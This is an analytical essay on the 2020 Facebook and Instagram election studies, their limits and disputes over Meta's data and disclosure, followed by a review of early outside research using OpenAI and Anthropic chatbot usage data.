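None of the feed experiments took people off Facebook. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reports the political results of the six-week deactivation experiment that also measured users' emotional state. The samples were 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who had been spending more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. The researchers offered a randomly chosen 27% of each sample $150 to stay away for all six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay away for the first week only. Over the remaining five weeks,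 the larger payment cut daily use by about 83%.

The clearest effect was on political participation, which fell by 0.167 standard deviations among people who left Facebook and by 0.090 among those who left Instagram. Most of the drop was in online activity, such as posting about politics and signing petitions. The team found no detectable change in turnout and could rule out effects larger than about 1.6 percentage points in either direction.

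Leaving Facebook also made people worse at recognising recent news, by 0.098 standard deviations. For instance, they were less likely to know that undercover agents had foiled a plot to kidnap the governor of Michigan. But they were also less likely to believe three false stories, including one that millions of fraudulent ballots had been cast. The overall improvement in telling true claims from false ones was not significant after the team corrected for the number of outcomes it tested. Still, the two results make sense if Facebook spreads both real news and misinformation.

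Affective polarisation fell by about 0.03 standard deviations on each platform, and neither estimate was statistically significant. Allcott and colleagues call this small relative to the long-term trend in American affective polarisation, which has grown by 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978. It is small compared with the total growth over that period. But taken at face value, the Facebook estimate means that five weeks away reversed about a year and a half of growth, with a confidence interval from zero to twice that. The result therefore doesn't show that Facebook has no effect on polarisation.

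The result for vote choice is also hard to interpret. The researchers counted a vote for Trump as 1, a vote for Biden as −1 and anything else as 0. Leaving Facebook lowered the average by 0.026, the equivalent of 1.3% of Trump voters switching to Biden. This fell just short of the preregistered threshold for significance. Allcott and colleagues reasonably doubt the result because people's opinion of Trump barely moved. Given that small change in opinion, one would expect the vote measure to fall by only about 0.008.

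*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* describes the fifth experiment, with 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. For six weeks Meta removed every political ad from some participants' feeds and filled the space with other ads. A second treatment group on Facebook lost only the political ads that campaigns had targeted with their own data, such as lists of supporters. People in the control group saw an average of 23 political ads a week on Facebook and six on Instagram. The team had planned to continue into December, but Meta unexpectedly stopped running political ads on 4 November. This ended the comparison because the control group no longer saw political ads either.

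Removing the ads had no detectable effect on any of the nine main outcomes, including knowledge, polarisation and votes. One likely reason is that campaigns mostly addressed their own supporters. On Facebook, 46% of the presidential ads participants saw were requests for donations, and only 26% were meant to persuade.

These intervals are reassuring about polarisation, where the team could rule out changes of more than 0.043 standard deviations, but they do not exclude effects on votes large enough to matter in a close state. For votes, the team could rule out only effects of more than 0.027 on the same scale from −1 to 1, or 2.7 percentage points on the gap between the candidates. Biden won Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin by less than one point each. The results are also consistent with ads gaining up to 30 net votes per $1,000, five times the return that the paper cites for television, so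 the ads may well have been worth buying.

The vote results also show why preregistration was useful. Leaving Facebook appeared to lower support for Trump by 0.026 on the vote scale, while removing only the targeted ads appeared to raise it by 0.027. Either result could have been reported as evidence that Facebook tilted the election. But both teams had committed in advance to correct for the number of outcomes they tested, and neither result was statistically significant after the correction. The advertising result was doubtful for another reason too, because removing all the ads, including the targeted ones, had no such effect.

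### What only Meta could provide

Outsiders could have run some version of the deactivation experiment by paying people to leave a platform. Several teams had done so before 2020, although Allcott and colleagues' Facebook sample was more than ten times larger than any earlier one they knew of. The feed experiments are different because Meta could change the ranking for some users and not others without telling them which group they were in. People who accept $150 to give up Facebook know they have given it up, which may affect their survey answers.

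Meta also had data on what people saw. The fourth of the initial papers, which contained no experiment, traced 640,000 political news links from 35,000 websites through the feeds of 208 million American adults between September 2020 and February 2021. Iyer describes how the team counted three audiences for each link: the people who could have seen it because a friend, group or Page had posted it, those who did see it, and those who then clicked or reacted. An outsider might collect the second and third counts from volunteers, but the first requires a record of posts that Facebook could have shown and didn't, which users have no way of knowing about.

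Liberals and conservatives saw largely different political news, and the separation grew from each stage to the next. Far more links had an almost entirely conservative audience than an almost entirely liberal one. Of the links that Meta's fact-checkers had rated false, 97% had more conservative than liberal viewers, although such links were a very small share of the total, according to the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023). These figures can't establish how much of the separation the algorithm caused, because users had chosen their own friends, groups and Pages.

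Linking platform data, surveys and public records also helped the researchers check whether dropout had distorted their results. In the deactivation study, about one participant in ten never completed the survey after the election, and dropout was slightly higher in the control group. In an ordinary survey experiment, the researchers could only have guessed whether this mattered. Here they still had voting records and platform data for the people who had dropped out, so they could estimate the effects on those outcomes with and without them. The estimates differed by less than one standard error.

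For comparison, Li, Bond and colleagues (2026), in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, studied the same election without Meta's help. They hired a polling company to survey people every two weeks and used software to record how long volunteers spent on each platform, which gave them tracking data on 624 people for the election. Those who spent more time on Facebook were no worse at telling true stories from false ones. But the software recorded time and visits, not whether people were reading election rumours or looking at family photographs, and the study did not randomly assign people to use Facebook more or less. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their averages could hide an effect of particular kinds of use. Allcott and colleagues' experiment did find lower belief in particular false stories among people who left the platform.

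### Wagner's verdict and the replies

Wagner published his assessment in *Science* alongside the first papers. He called the research rigorous, carefully checked, transparent, ethical and path-breaking, and he considered the results trustworthy. But he concluded that the project should not be a model for future work between companies and universities, because the academics had "independence by permission", which meant that Meta granted it and set its limits.

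His evidence is mostly about what the academics could study, and only occasionally about what they could say. Some of them wanted to design and test new features that might reduce polarisation. Meta refused any design that needed new engineering, so they could only switch off or turn down existing features. Officially, Meta could reject a design only on grounds of law, privacy or feasibility, but a company can call almost any new feature infeasible, and outsiders are poorly placed to argue.

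In another episode, the lead researchers on one paper asked Meta for data on who was connected to whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted the paper, one of the academics remarked that it would have been nice to have the network data, and a Meta researcher replied that they could have done it. When the academic objected that Meta had said no, the Meta researcher explained that another team on the project was using a different kind of network data. Wagner doesn't know whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding. Former Meta employees had told him that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. On methods, however, he saw that Meta's researchers were eager to offer suggestions.

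A contract can't easily solve this problem, because academics can't ask for a dataset they don't know exists. CITAP's *The 2020 election on Facebook* quotes Wagner, who wrote that "researchers don't know what they don't know" and that companies have no clear incentive to tell them. (CITAP is a research centre, and one of its senior researchers worked on the project.) Wagner wants legal protection for company researchers who share data and explain internal workings to outsiders.

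He also questions the order in which the papers came out. Meta's researchers told him that they expected the feed experiments to show the smallest effects, and they recommended finishing those first. In a *Science* news story, part of which appears in the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?*, he said that they had pushed for this, and that it could be read as an attempt to make the first widely noticed results reassuring. The suspicion is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak. The academics had their own reasons to agree, since experiments are quicker to analyse and easier to place in a leading journal. The first batch also included the paper on segregated news audiences, which was hardly flattering to Facebook.

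The academics defended the project's integrity more than its model of collaboration. In their joint statement, they emphasised that Meta could not censor findings and that they had made the final decisions. Guess told Princeton SPIA (2023), his university's school of public affairs, that he had helped decide which questions to ask, which data to collect and how to design the experiments, and called the work very collaborative. But Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?* (2023) found that people involved in the project praised the access but warned against basing future collaborations on independence by permission. Wagner and the academics therefore disagree less on the main point than one might expect.

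Meta's account was more favourable to the company. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, wrote that the external researchers had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout". In *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media*, he also presented the results as further evidence that key features of Meta's platforms do not "alone" cause harmful polarisation or have meaningful effects on political attitudes. Stroud replied that the papers did not support all of this and that the academics would not make that statement. Wagner objected that no serious researcher believes social media is the only cause of polarisation, so finding that it isn't means little.

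Meta had wanted to release Clegg's statement before the papers appeared. Stroud and Tucker objected strongly, and Meta waited. The academics hired their own public relations team and refused to meet Meta's. The contract's rules on who controlled the text of a paper did not cover Meta's communications staff, and nothing obliged them to describe the results as the authors would.

*Science* erred in the other direction by overstating the role of Meta's algorithms. Platformer reports that a representative of the journal wrote to Meta that the findings suggested the company's algorithms were an important part of what keeps people divided. The journal titled its package of papers "Wired to Split" and rejected a request from Meta and the outside researchers to add a question mark. The request was justified in this case, because the experiments had found no detectable change in division when Meta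 altered the algorithm, and the study of news audiences could not isolate the algorithm's role.

### How far the results reach

Stroud and Tucker said they did not know why attitudes had stayed the same. Three months may be too short to change them, or the platforms may already have shaped those attitudes over more than a decade. Nyhan and colleagues looked for larger effects among people who had joined Facebook more recently and found none. This is slight evidence against the second explanation, but they still say that longer experiments, or experiments on new users, are necessary.

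The timing was also unhelpful. Wagner thinks researchers are probably least likely to see polarisation fall during an election campaign, and that an ideal study would have started nearly two years before the vote. There is some evidence for this. An experiment before the 2018 midterms found that leaving Facebook reduced polarisation on the issues by 0.10 standard deviations, while the 2020 study ruled out effects of more than 0.04. Allcott and colleagues suggest that in 2020 people were hearing about politics from so many other sources that Facebook made less difference, although the two studies also asked about different issues. Meta also had emergency measures in force at the time to show people higher-quality news.

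All the participants lived in the United States. Wagner argues that this kept the work manageable, but that the arrangement would be hard to copy elsewhere because few universities could let their staff work for years on such a project without outside pay. At least some evidence on deactivation comes from abroad. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* reports an experiment during the 2022 French presidential election whose results on news knowledge and well-being agreed with the earlier research. The feed results are harder to generalise, and an experiment on X, run without the company's cooperation, did find that the platform's algorithm shifted people's political views.

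Participants also chose to take part. Meta showed the Facebook invitation to 14.6 million people, and 1.3% of them consented. Those who joined were more liberal than other users, used Facebook more, and saw more political content. The researchers gave more weight to underrepresented groups, but weighting by age or party won't help if people who distrust Facebook stay out of its studies and also react differently to its feed.

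The participants' friends kept their usual feeds, so people in the chronological group still saw posts that the algorithm had shown to their friends, who then liked or reshared them. The experiment therefore measured only the effect of changing some users' feeds, not what would happen if Facebook abandoned its algorithm for everyone.

The echo chamber experiment was also limited to reducing like-minded content, because the researchers did not want to risk making anyone more extreme. Increasing such content might polarise people even though reducing it does not make them less polarised.

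### Reanalysing the data in Michigan

Other researchers can check much of this work. The Social Media Archive, run by the University of Michigan data centre ICPSR, opened its first datasets from the study to applicants on the day the first papers appeared (ICPSR, *Data from U.S. 2020 Presidential Election Facebook and Instagram Study Now Available*, 2023). The files behind the echo chamber paper cover the experiment's participants, people's exposure to posts and engagement with them, the political make-up of users' networks, users' attributes, and NORC's survey data.

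Applicants need approval from their university's ethics board, and the university must sign a data agreement. ICPSR, rather than Meta, vets the applications and aims to respond within two to four weeks. Researchers then work inside a virtual enclave, a secure remote system. They may use the data only for research on elections or to validate the study's findings, because that is what participants agreed to.

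Within those rules, a sceptic can test whether a result depends on the weights, the control variables or the way the authors combined survey questions into an index. She can also look for effects in groups the authors did not examine. She can't redo the analysis from Facebook's raw logs, because the archive holds de-identified data that Meta's staff had already processed. The team also cut the link between survey answers and identities in February 2023, which in practice prevents anyone from matching the same people to their votes in later elections.

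Anyone who reanalyses the files also depends on Meta's definitions. In *Author Correction*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) removed a row from a supplementary table because they had described one variable wrongly. They had presented it as a count of penalties under Facebook's policy against coordinated fake accounts, but that policy doesn't apply to individual pieces of content, and the variable had not measured its enforcement. The mistake did not affect the main results, but an outsider could hardly find such an error by rerunning the analysis, because the numbers would be the same whatever the column was called.

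## Checking whether the company changed the system, the data or the record

A sceptic also can't learn from rerunning an analysis whether the product stayed the same during the study, whether the files covered everyone the company said they did, or whether the company has other, unpublished results. Critics have raised all three doubts about Facebook, and most of their checks would also work for a chatbot.

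### Did the system change during the study?

The experiment with a chronological feed ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020 and used Facebook's usual feed as the control. Around the election, Facebook introduced 63 emergency changes, known as "break-glass" measures, to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. The control condition therefore changed partway through the experiment and differed from the feed users had at other times. The paper by Guess and colleagues did not report the changes.

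In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, a 2024 letter in *Science*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues tried to work out how much this mattered. They used a separate dataset that Meta had shared with academics, which counted views of links that users had shared at least 100 times. They sorted more than a thousand news outlets by their ratings for factual reporting and plotted weekly views over the year around the experiment. From 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021, untrustworthy outlets' share of news views was about 24% lower. Ratings from a second organisation gave similar results.

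University College Dublin, one of the universities involved, stated the finding more strongly than the letter does. It announced in *New eLetter in Science questions Meta-funded study* (2024) that the changes cut views of misinformation by at least 24%. The letter reports a drop of around 24% in the share of news views that went to untrustworthy outlets, which also publish accurate stories, and calls the emergency changes only the likely cause.

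### How much the emergency changes could explain

Guess and colleagues had found that untrustworthy content took up a 40.9% smaller share of the usual feed than of the chronological one. (This is the 69% increase from the chronological feed, measured from the other side.) If the chronological feed's level is 100, the usual feed's level was 59.1. Suppose the emergency changes had lowered that figure by 24%. Without them it would have been

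59.1 / (1 − 0.24) ≈ 77.8

and the gap would have been about 22% instead of 40.9%. Facebook's ordinary algorithm would still have shown people less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed, but its advantage would have been only about half as large.

This correction rests on strong assumptions. It treats the emergency changes as the cause of the whole drop, although the supply of election news was changing in the same weeks. Bagchi and colleagues point out that a surge in election misinformation may have hidden part of the changes' effect, so the true reduction could be larger than 24%. It could also be smaller if the changes kept some untrustworthy links from reaching 100 shares, because the dataset would then exclude those links and all their views, which would make the fall look bigger than it was.

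The correction also assumes that the drop lasted throughout the experiment, but it lasted 51 of the 91 days, according to Bagchi and colleagues' own dates. If people viewed about the same amount of news each day, the average reduction over the experiment was about 13%, and the corrected gap is about 32%.

Finally, the correction assumes that the emergency changes did not affect the chronological feed. If Facebook removed a post or made it harder to share, people with the chronological feed saw less of it too. If the changes had lowered the figures for both feeds by the same 24%, the gap would have been 40.9% with or without them.

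Some evidence suggests that both feeds were affected. *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024), another paper from the 2020 partnership, traced about a billion posts that Americans reshared between July 2020 and February 2021. Among posts with at least 100 reshares, the number that fact-checkers had rated false fell by about 90% between July and December, compared with about 30% for all posts. As far as the researchers could tell, Facebook had not significantly changed how it ranked the feed. The emergency measures worked through content moderation, such as a "virality circuit breaker" that slowed the spread of misinformation. If so, they probably reached the chronological feed as well, and the correction should be smaller.

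The two analyses also differ on timing. In González-Bailón and colleagues' data, misinformation had been falling since July and rose again when Facebook withdrew emergency measures in December. The drop that Bagchi and colleagues found began at the election and lasted until March. This may be partly because they counted different things. Ordinary users started 89% of the widely shared posts rated false, and most posts by users contain no link, so a dataset of links misses those posts. Lazer told Northeastern Global News that Facebook had changed many things at once and that nobody could say which had mattered.

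Plotting the gap between the two feeds week by week would resolve much of this uncertainty. The gap should have widened sharply in early November if the emergency changes affected only the usual feed, and stayed about the same if they affected both equally.

### What the original authors replied

Guess and colleagues replied that they had compared the chronological feed with the algorithm Facebook was using at the time. They accepted that their results "might have been different" with another algorithm, the ADM+S Centre reports. But they maintained that their conclusions stood and that they had warned of this possibility in the original paper.

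This defends the study's internal validity, meaning that it correctly measured the difference between the two feeds its participants had. Bagchi and colleagues argue that the change affected the validity of the study as well as its conclusions. The original authors have the better case on internal validity, because the study assigned feeds at random and both groups lived through the same election and the same emergency. The problem is how far the result generalises. Most readers wanted to know what Facebook's algorithm does in ordinary times, and the paper did not tell them about Facebook's emergency measures during the experiment.

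*Science* published an editorial, Thorp and Vinson's *Context matters in social media* (2024), alongside the letter. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report excerpted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, the editors wanted the caveat to be more prominent than a comment below the paper.

Facebook had publicly announced that it was changing the feed, but Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reports that Wagner, the project's observer, told Thorp that the researchers had not discussed the subject much. Meta told Thorp that it had been forthcoming. González-Bailón and colleagues write that the academics asked Meta for more details of the measures but did not receive them, so they had to reconstruct the timeline from public sources.

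Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company that knows researchers are studying it could change its product to look better. Nobody has produced evidence that Facebook did so in 2020, and fear of unrest over the election is enough to explain the measures it took. But a change made for other reasons can distort a result just as much as one made to influence the study, so some researchers want companies to keep public change logs.

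The dispute is mainly about what people saw, and it may matter less for what they believed. Another experiment from the project, *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (*Science Advances*, 2026), cut participants' exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70% and found no measurable effects on their attitudes. That makes it less likely that the emergency changes hid a large effect of such sources. But this experiment also took place during the 2020 election, when participants may already have been seeing unusually little misinformation.

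### Will the result outlast the version?

A company that changes nothing during a study may still make changes soon afterwards. Temporal validity is the extent to which a result still holds at a later time. Bagchi and colleagues take the idea from the political scientist Kevin Munger, who argued in 2019 that field experiments are of limited value when conditions change quickly and nobody can repeat the experiments.

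Facebook's feed changed after 2020. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) tracked 5.2 million posts by 40 US news organisations from January 2016 to February 2025. Between 2021 and 2024, reactions to these posts fell by 78%, although the organisations did not post less, while reactions to 21 non-news pages, such as those of Walmart, Netflix and the National Football League, rose by 78%. Facebook had begun reducing political content in 2021, and Meta abandoned the policy in January 2025. A researcher who repeated the echo chamber experiment in 2023 would probably have found much less political news to remove.

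Talaga and colleagues used changepoint detection, a statistical search for dates on which the level or trend of a series shifts, and found 11 such dates. They also listed 399 policy announcements by Facebook over those nine years, about one every eight days. Almost any shift will fall close to an announcement, so the timing alone is weak evidence that Facebook caused the shifts. The comparison with non-news pages is more informative, because a general loss of interest in Facebook would have hurt the Walmart and Netflix pages too.

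However, the change may also have affected the comparison pages. If Facebook filled the space left by news with posts from Netflix, then Netflix gained from the change, and comparing news with Netflix exaggerates the loss. This is the same interference problem as before, but between pages instead of people. It can't account for the 78% fall in reactions to news itself.

A break in a series is much harder to interpret without a suitable comparison. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues, 2024) found two breaks in how Americans engaged with news links between 2017 and 2020, each close in time to a known update of Facebook's ranking. After both, the news that liberals engaged with differed more from the news that conservatives engaged with, and the average quality of the news fell. But the second update probably came in March 2020, as the pandemic was shutting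 down much of American life, and engagement with other links followed a similar trend. Fraxanet and colleagues say they can't tell whether the algorithm or something else was responsible.

A search for breaks will also miss a change that the company phases in, or that affects something the researcher isn't counting. With a chatbot, a researcher can send the same political questions every day of the study and look for a sudden change in the answers. But if the company changes the model only for some accounts, hers may not be one of them.

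### Is the data complete?

Social Science One, Facebook's earlier project with academics, began in 2018 and released a dataset in February 2020. *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset Now Available For Academic Research* (Price, 2020), which reprints the announcement, describes more than 10 trillion numbers about 38 million links, each shared publicly more than 100 times. The dataset recorded what kinds of people had viewed, shared and reacted to each link, with noise added to protect their privacy.

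On 10 September 2021, Facebook admitted that the data it had given researchers left out about half of its US users. It had accidentally excluded everyone whose political leaning it could not detect. Facebook apologised to the researchers on a call and said that data from other countries did not appear to be affected. Reports differ on how many people were told. The *Washington Post* report excerpted in Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data* mentions a call with roughly three dozen researchers, while ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data* (2021) gives the number as 47.

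Fabio Giglietto, a professor at the University of Urbino in Italy, had found the error without inside access. He compared the dataset with the Widely Viewed Content Report, in which Facebook publishes figures on the most-viewed content in its feed, and the numbers didn't match (Tech Newsday, *Facebook Provides Researchers Probing Site Incomplete Data*, 2021). Researchers had been using the data for about two years by then. The error was easy to miss because the missing people made every US total too low without leaving a visible gap, and nothing in the files showed what the totals should have been.

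The missing users also differed from the rest. Fraxanet and colleagues analysed data that included people with no detectable political leaning. This group viewed far more news links than the politically classified groups but reacted to, shared and commented on far fewer of the links it saw. Leaving these people out makes Facebook's users look more politically engaged than they are.

*Addendum to: Research note* (Allen, Mobius and colleagues, 2022) repeated an earlier analysis with the corrected data. The estimated share of link clicks that went to fake news in December 2018 fell from 10% to 7%. The error had therefore made Facebook look worse than it was, which counts against the company having introduced it deliberately. Other researchers could not correct their work immediately. Bailey, Gregersen and Roesner added a note to their paper saying that it described only half of US users.

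Even the corrected figure was far too high as an estimate for Facebook as a whole. In a representative panel run by the research company Nielsen, only 2.5% of clicks from Facebook went to fake news. Allen and colleagues attribute the difference to the rule that a link needed 100 public shares to enter the dataset. Among links that people view, fake news is more likely than other content to be shared publicly, so the dataset contained too much of it. This rule, which Facebook had disclosed from the start, distorted the estimate more than the hidden error did.

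The same rule can make a change in the product look like a change in society. *Unexpected consequences of a simple threshold* compared the dataset's monthly totals for 46 countries from 2017 to 2021 and found nearly identical trends in very different places, which national politics is unlikely to have produced. The paper attributes the pattern to changes in Facebook's ranking, which altered how many links reached 100 shares. A researcher with data from only one country could easily have concluded that its people were gaining or losing interest in the news. Fraxanet and colleagues used the same dataset, so the breaks they found also call for caution.

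Comparing totals with public figures takes little effort, but it works only if both figures count the same thing, and companies change their definitions. According to the correction log for Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report*, Meta began to change how it compiled its lists of links and websites in May 2022, and for one edition it published both the old and new versions. Publishing both was good practice because readers could see how much of any difference came from the method.

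The check also fails if the company made the same mistake in both figures, or if the total is right but the details are wrong. Facebook could have included every user and still recorded the wrong political leaning for half of them. An independent panel such as Nielsen's offers some protection against a mistake shared by both figures, though panels are much smaller and have their own errors.

### What did the company leave unpublished?

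In November 2025, lawyers for US school districts suing Meta and other social media companies filed a brief describing an internal Meta study called Project Mercury. According to *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), a Reuters report carried by Insurance Journal, Meta's scientists worked with Nielsen in 2020 to test what happened when people stopped using Facebook. Those who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The lawyers allege that Meta then ended the project and did not publish the results. They quote one employee who insisted that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison, and another who worried that staying silent would resemble the tobacco industry's conduct.

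Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the company had stopped the study because its method was flawed. Participants who expect to feel better without Facebook may report feeling better even if leaving didn't help them. Stone said Project Mercury was a pilot meant to overcome this problem but had failed to do so, LegalReader reports. He also accused the plaintiffs of cherry-picking quotes. The underlying documents were not public when the filing appeared, and Meta had asked the court to strike them.

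Stone's objection is reasonable, but it applies to every experiment in which people know they have left a platform. That includes the 2020 deactivation study by Allcott and colleagues, which also found that people felt slightly better without Facebook. The Mercury result is therefore plausible, and Meta could have published it with a warning that participants' expectations might have influenced it. The filing also accuses Meta of telling Congress that it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. The quoted findings are weaker evidence for this accusation because they concern people who stopped using Facebook, not teenage girls in particular.

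In December 2025, *WIRED* reported a similar accusation against OpenAI, that it had become more guarded about publishing unfavourable results from its economic research, such as findings on jobs that AI might replace. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* summarises the report, which linked at least two employees' departures to the dispute. One of them, data scientist Tom Cunningham, moved to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI told *WIRED* that its economists do rigorous work on AI's possible disruptions as well as its benefits.

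OpenAI has since published at least one unflattering result. Fortune's *Buried in OpenAI's latest research* (2026) describes an August 2026 report in which OpenAI found no correlation between companies' use of AI and their revenue per employee. A graph in the report also showed that total business usage had stopped growing in late 2025. OpenAI's finance chief promoted the report by citing early-career employees' heavy use of the product. So OpenAI does not suppress every unflattering result, but one published report can't show what happened to the work that Cunningham and his colleagues were worried about.

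Selective publication can mislead readers even if every published study is sound, and they can't detect it by checking those studies. Suppose a chatbot has no effect on loneliness, and its developer runs ten studies, each with a standard error of 0.05 standard deviations. By chance, about five will show some improvement. If the developer publishes only those, the average published benefit will be about 0.04 standard deviations, roughly the effect that Allcott and colleagues found for leaving Instagram.

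She could detect it if the developer had registered all ten studies in advance, because five would have no published results, but she would have to allow time for slow studies. The 2020 partnership registered its studies, but the experiment on untrustworthy sources appeared only in July 2026, more than five years after the election. Until then, an outsider who saw only the registration could not have told whether the work was slow or someone had stopped it.

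Companies seldom register their internal experiments publicly, so outsiders usually have no list to check. A court case or a former employee may reveal an experiment, as happened with Project Mercury, but usually long after the product has changed. Outsiders learn mainly about studies that somebody thought worth fighting over, so it is hard to judge how common suppression is.

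## Working with an AI developer: the first outside studies of chatbot use

OpenAI and Anthropic have both let outside researchers work with their usage data. In 2025 OpenAI published two studies with the MIT Media Lab on emotional use of ChatGPT, and a study by its own economists and outside academics of what people use ChatGPT for. In spring 2026 Anthropic let groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR use conversations with Claude to study questions of their own. Anthropic believes these were the first public, independent studies by outsiders using an AI company's usage data. Unlike Meta in 2020, neither company experimented on its ordinary users in these projects.

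| Study | Who chose the questions | Who handled the data | Who signed the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT use (2025) | OpenAI's economists and a Harvard economist | OpenAI, with automated classifiers | Seven authors, six of them with ties to OpenAI |
| Emotional use of ChatGPT: analysis of logs (2025) | OpenAI and MIT | OpenAI, with automated classifiers | OpenAI and MIT |
| Emotional use of ChatGPT: randomised trial (2025) | OpenAI and MIT | MIT, which ran the trial | MIT and OpenAI |
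| Anthropic's pilot (2026) | Stanford, Oxford and METR | Anthropic, with Claude as the classifier | The outside group alone |

### OpenAI's study with academic economists

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, sorted conversations by topic and purpose. OpenAI, in *How people are using ChatGPT*, puts the sample at 1.5 million conversations and credits the paper to its Economic Research team and the Harvard economist David Deming. That credit is fair, because the six authors other than Deming all had a post at OpenAI, including those who also worked at universities, according to the affiliations in *How Do 700 Million People Use ChatGPT?* from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business. One of the six was Tom Cunningham, whose later departure from OpenAI *WIRED* linked to a dispute over unfavourable research.

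The authors worked from labels that automated classifiers had given to users' messages, and did not read the messages. Practical guidance, information and writing accounted for nearly 80% of conversations, while programming and self-expression made up small shares. The classifier sorted messages into 24 topics, and it would most likely have labelled a voter's question about a candidate as seeking information, the same label it would have given a question about a football result.

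Chatterji and colleagues also conclude that ChatGPT provides economic value by helping people make decisions. The labels can show that people asked for advice at work, but not whether the advice was good. OpenAI went further in its announcement, citing the results as support for its belief that "access to AI should be treated as a basic right".

For the voter question, the most useful part of the study is how the researchers linked usage to users' jobs and education. They did this in a clean room, an outside vendor's secure system, and saw results only for groups of at least 100 users, according to the United Nations University's summary, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. So a developer can connect conversations to facts about people's lives, and in principle could connect them to voting records, without showing researchers any individual.

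### OpenAI and MIT on emotional use

OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* describes how the two organisations divided the work. OpenAI ran classifiers over nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions to look for signs of empathy, affection or support. MIT ran a preregistered four-week randomised trial with nearly 1,000 people.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes how OpenAI surveyed some users through a pop-up in ChatGPT and linked heavy users' answers to their conversations through a user identifier. Users counted as heavy if they were among the top 1,000 by number of messages sent in Advanced Voice Mode on any given day. Most conversations showed no emotional engagement. Emotionally engaged conversations made up a large part of use only for a small group of the heavy users, who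 were also more likely to call ChatGPT a friend.

Lonely people may seek out a chatbot's company, so this can't show how ChatGPT affected them. But OpenAI could also use the same pop-up in an experiment. If it had randomly given users one of two models in October 2026, it could have asked both groups about their politics in November and matched each user's answers to the model they were given.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes what is evidently the same MIT trial in more detail. The researchers assigned each of 981 people to one of nine conditions for 28 days. Each person used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and had open-ended, personal or non-personal conversations. Participants received a daily email with a survey and, if their condition required one, a topic to discuss.

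People assigned personal conversations ended up lonelier than the others but, at moderate levels of use, less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. An engaging voice led to no worse outcomes than a neutral voice or text. Voice was associated with better wellbeing when people used it briefly and worse wellbeing when they used it for long periods each day. That last result is harder to interpret because the researchers assigned the voice but participants chose how long to talk, and people having a bad month may have talked more. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab also describe the finding on extended daily use as a correlation.

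Everyone in the trial had ChatGPT, so it can't show whether using a chatbot makes people lonelier than not using one. It was also small for its purpose. With three equal groups of 327, the minimum detectable effect between any two is about 0.22 standard deviations. Adjusting for participants' answers at the start would reduce this to about 0.13 if those answers had a correlation of 0.8 with the answers at the end. That is still more than twice the effect of leaving Facebook for six weeks, so the trial would probably have missed harm from an engaging voice if it were only as large as the Facebook effect.

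### How Anthropic's pilot worked

The outside groups had the most independence in Anthropic's pilot, and they were also furthest from the data. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes each step. The company's Societal Impacts team began working with the three groups in February 2026. It chose them because they had expertise it lacked and because it already knew them and trusted them to handle the problems of a pilot. This was sensible for a first attempt, but a sceptic would prefer that someone outside the company chose the researchers.

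The contracts let Anthropic review the work on four grounds: users' privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, and the accuracy of the research. Otherwise the groups could publish what they liked, including findings inconvenient for Anthropic. The confidentiality ground could matter a great deal in a more sensitive study. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from a separate project with much closer access to the company, reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

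Each group submitted a proposal with a list of questions, which Anthropic calls facets, for Claude to answer about every conversation in a sample. One facet is whether the assistant ever pushes back on the user, and a group interested in elections could ask whether the user wants advice on how to vote. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) introduced the software for this, now called Anthropic Insights, as a way to study millions of conversations without anyone reading them. The software counts the answers to multiple-choice questions and groups similar answers to open questions into clusters. Claude writes a description of each cluster, and the software drops any cluster with too few conversations or accounts.

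Anthropic's staff helped the groups word their questions so that the tool could handle them. The company says its staff did not steer the groups towards flattering questions. The groups then tried out their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, where they could read the text and check Claude's answers. They could then revise the questions one last time, and Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed the final version.

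Anthropic ran the questions on its own users' data only after that. Each group got results from its own random sample of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Stanford's and Oxford's samples came from Claude.ai, and METR's came from Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Anthropic included only users on Free, Pro or Max plans, which left out Team, Enterprise and API customers. For Claude Code, it also included only users who had agreed to let it train models on their data. The absence of company accounts is a real limitation for Stanford's study, which looked at how people work with AI.

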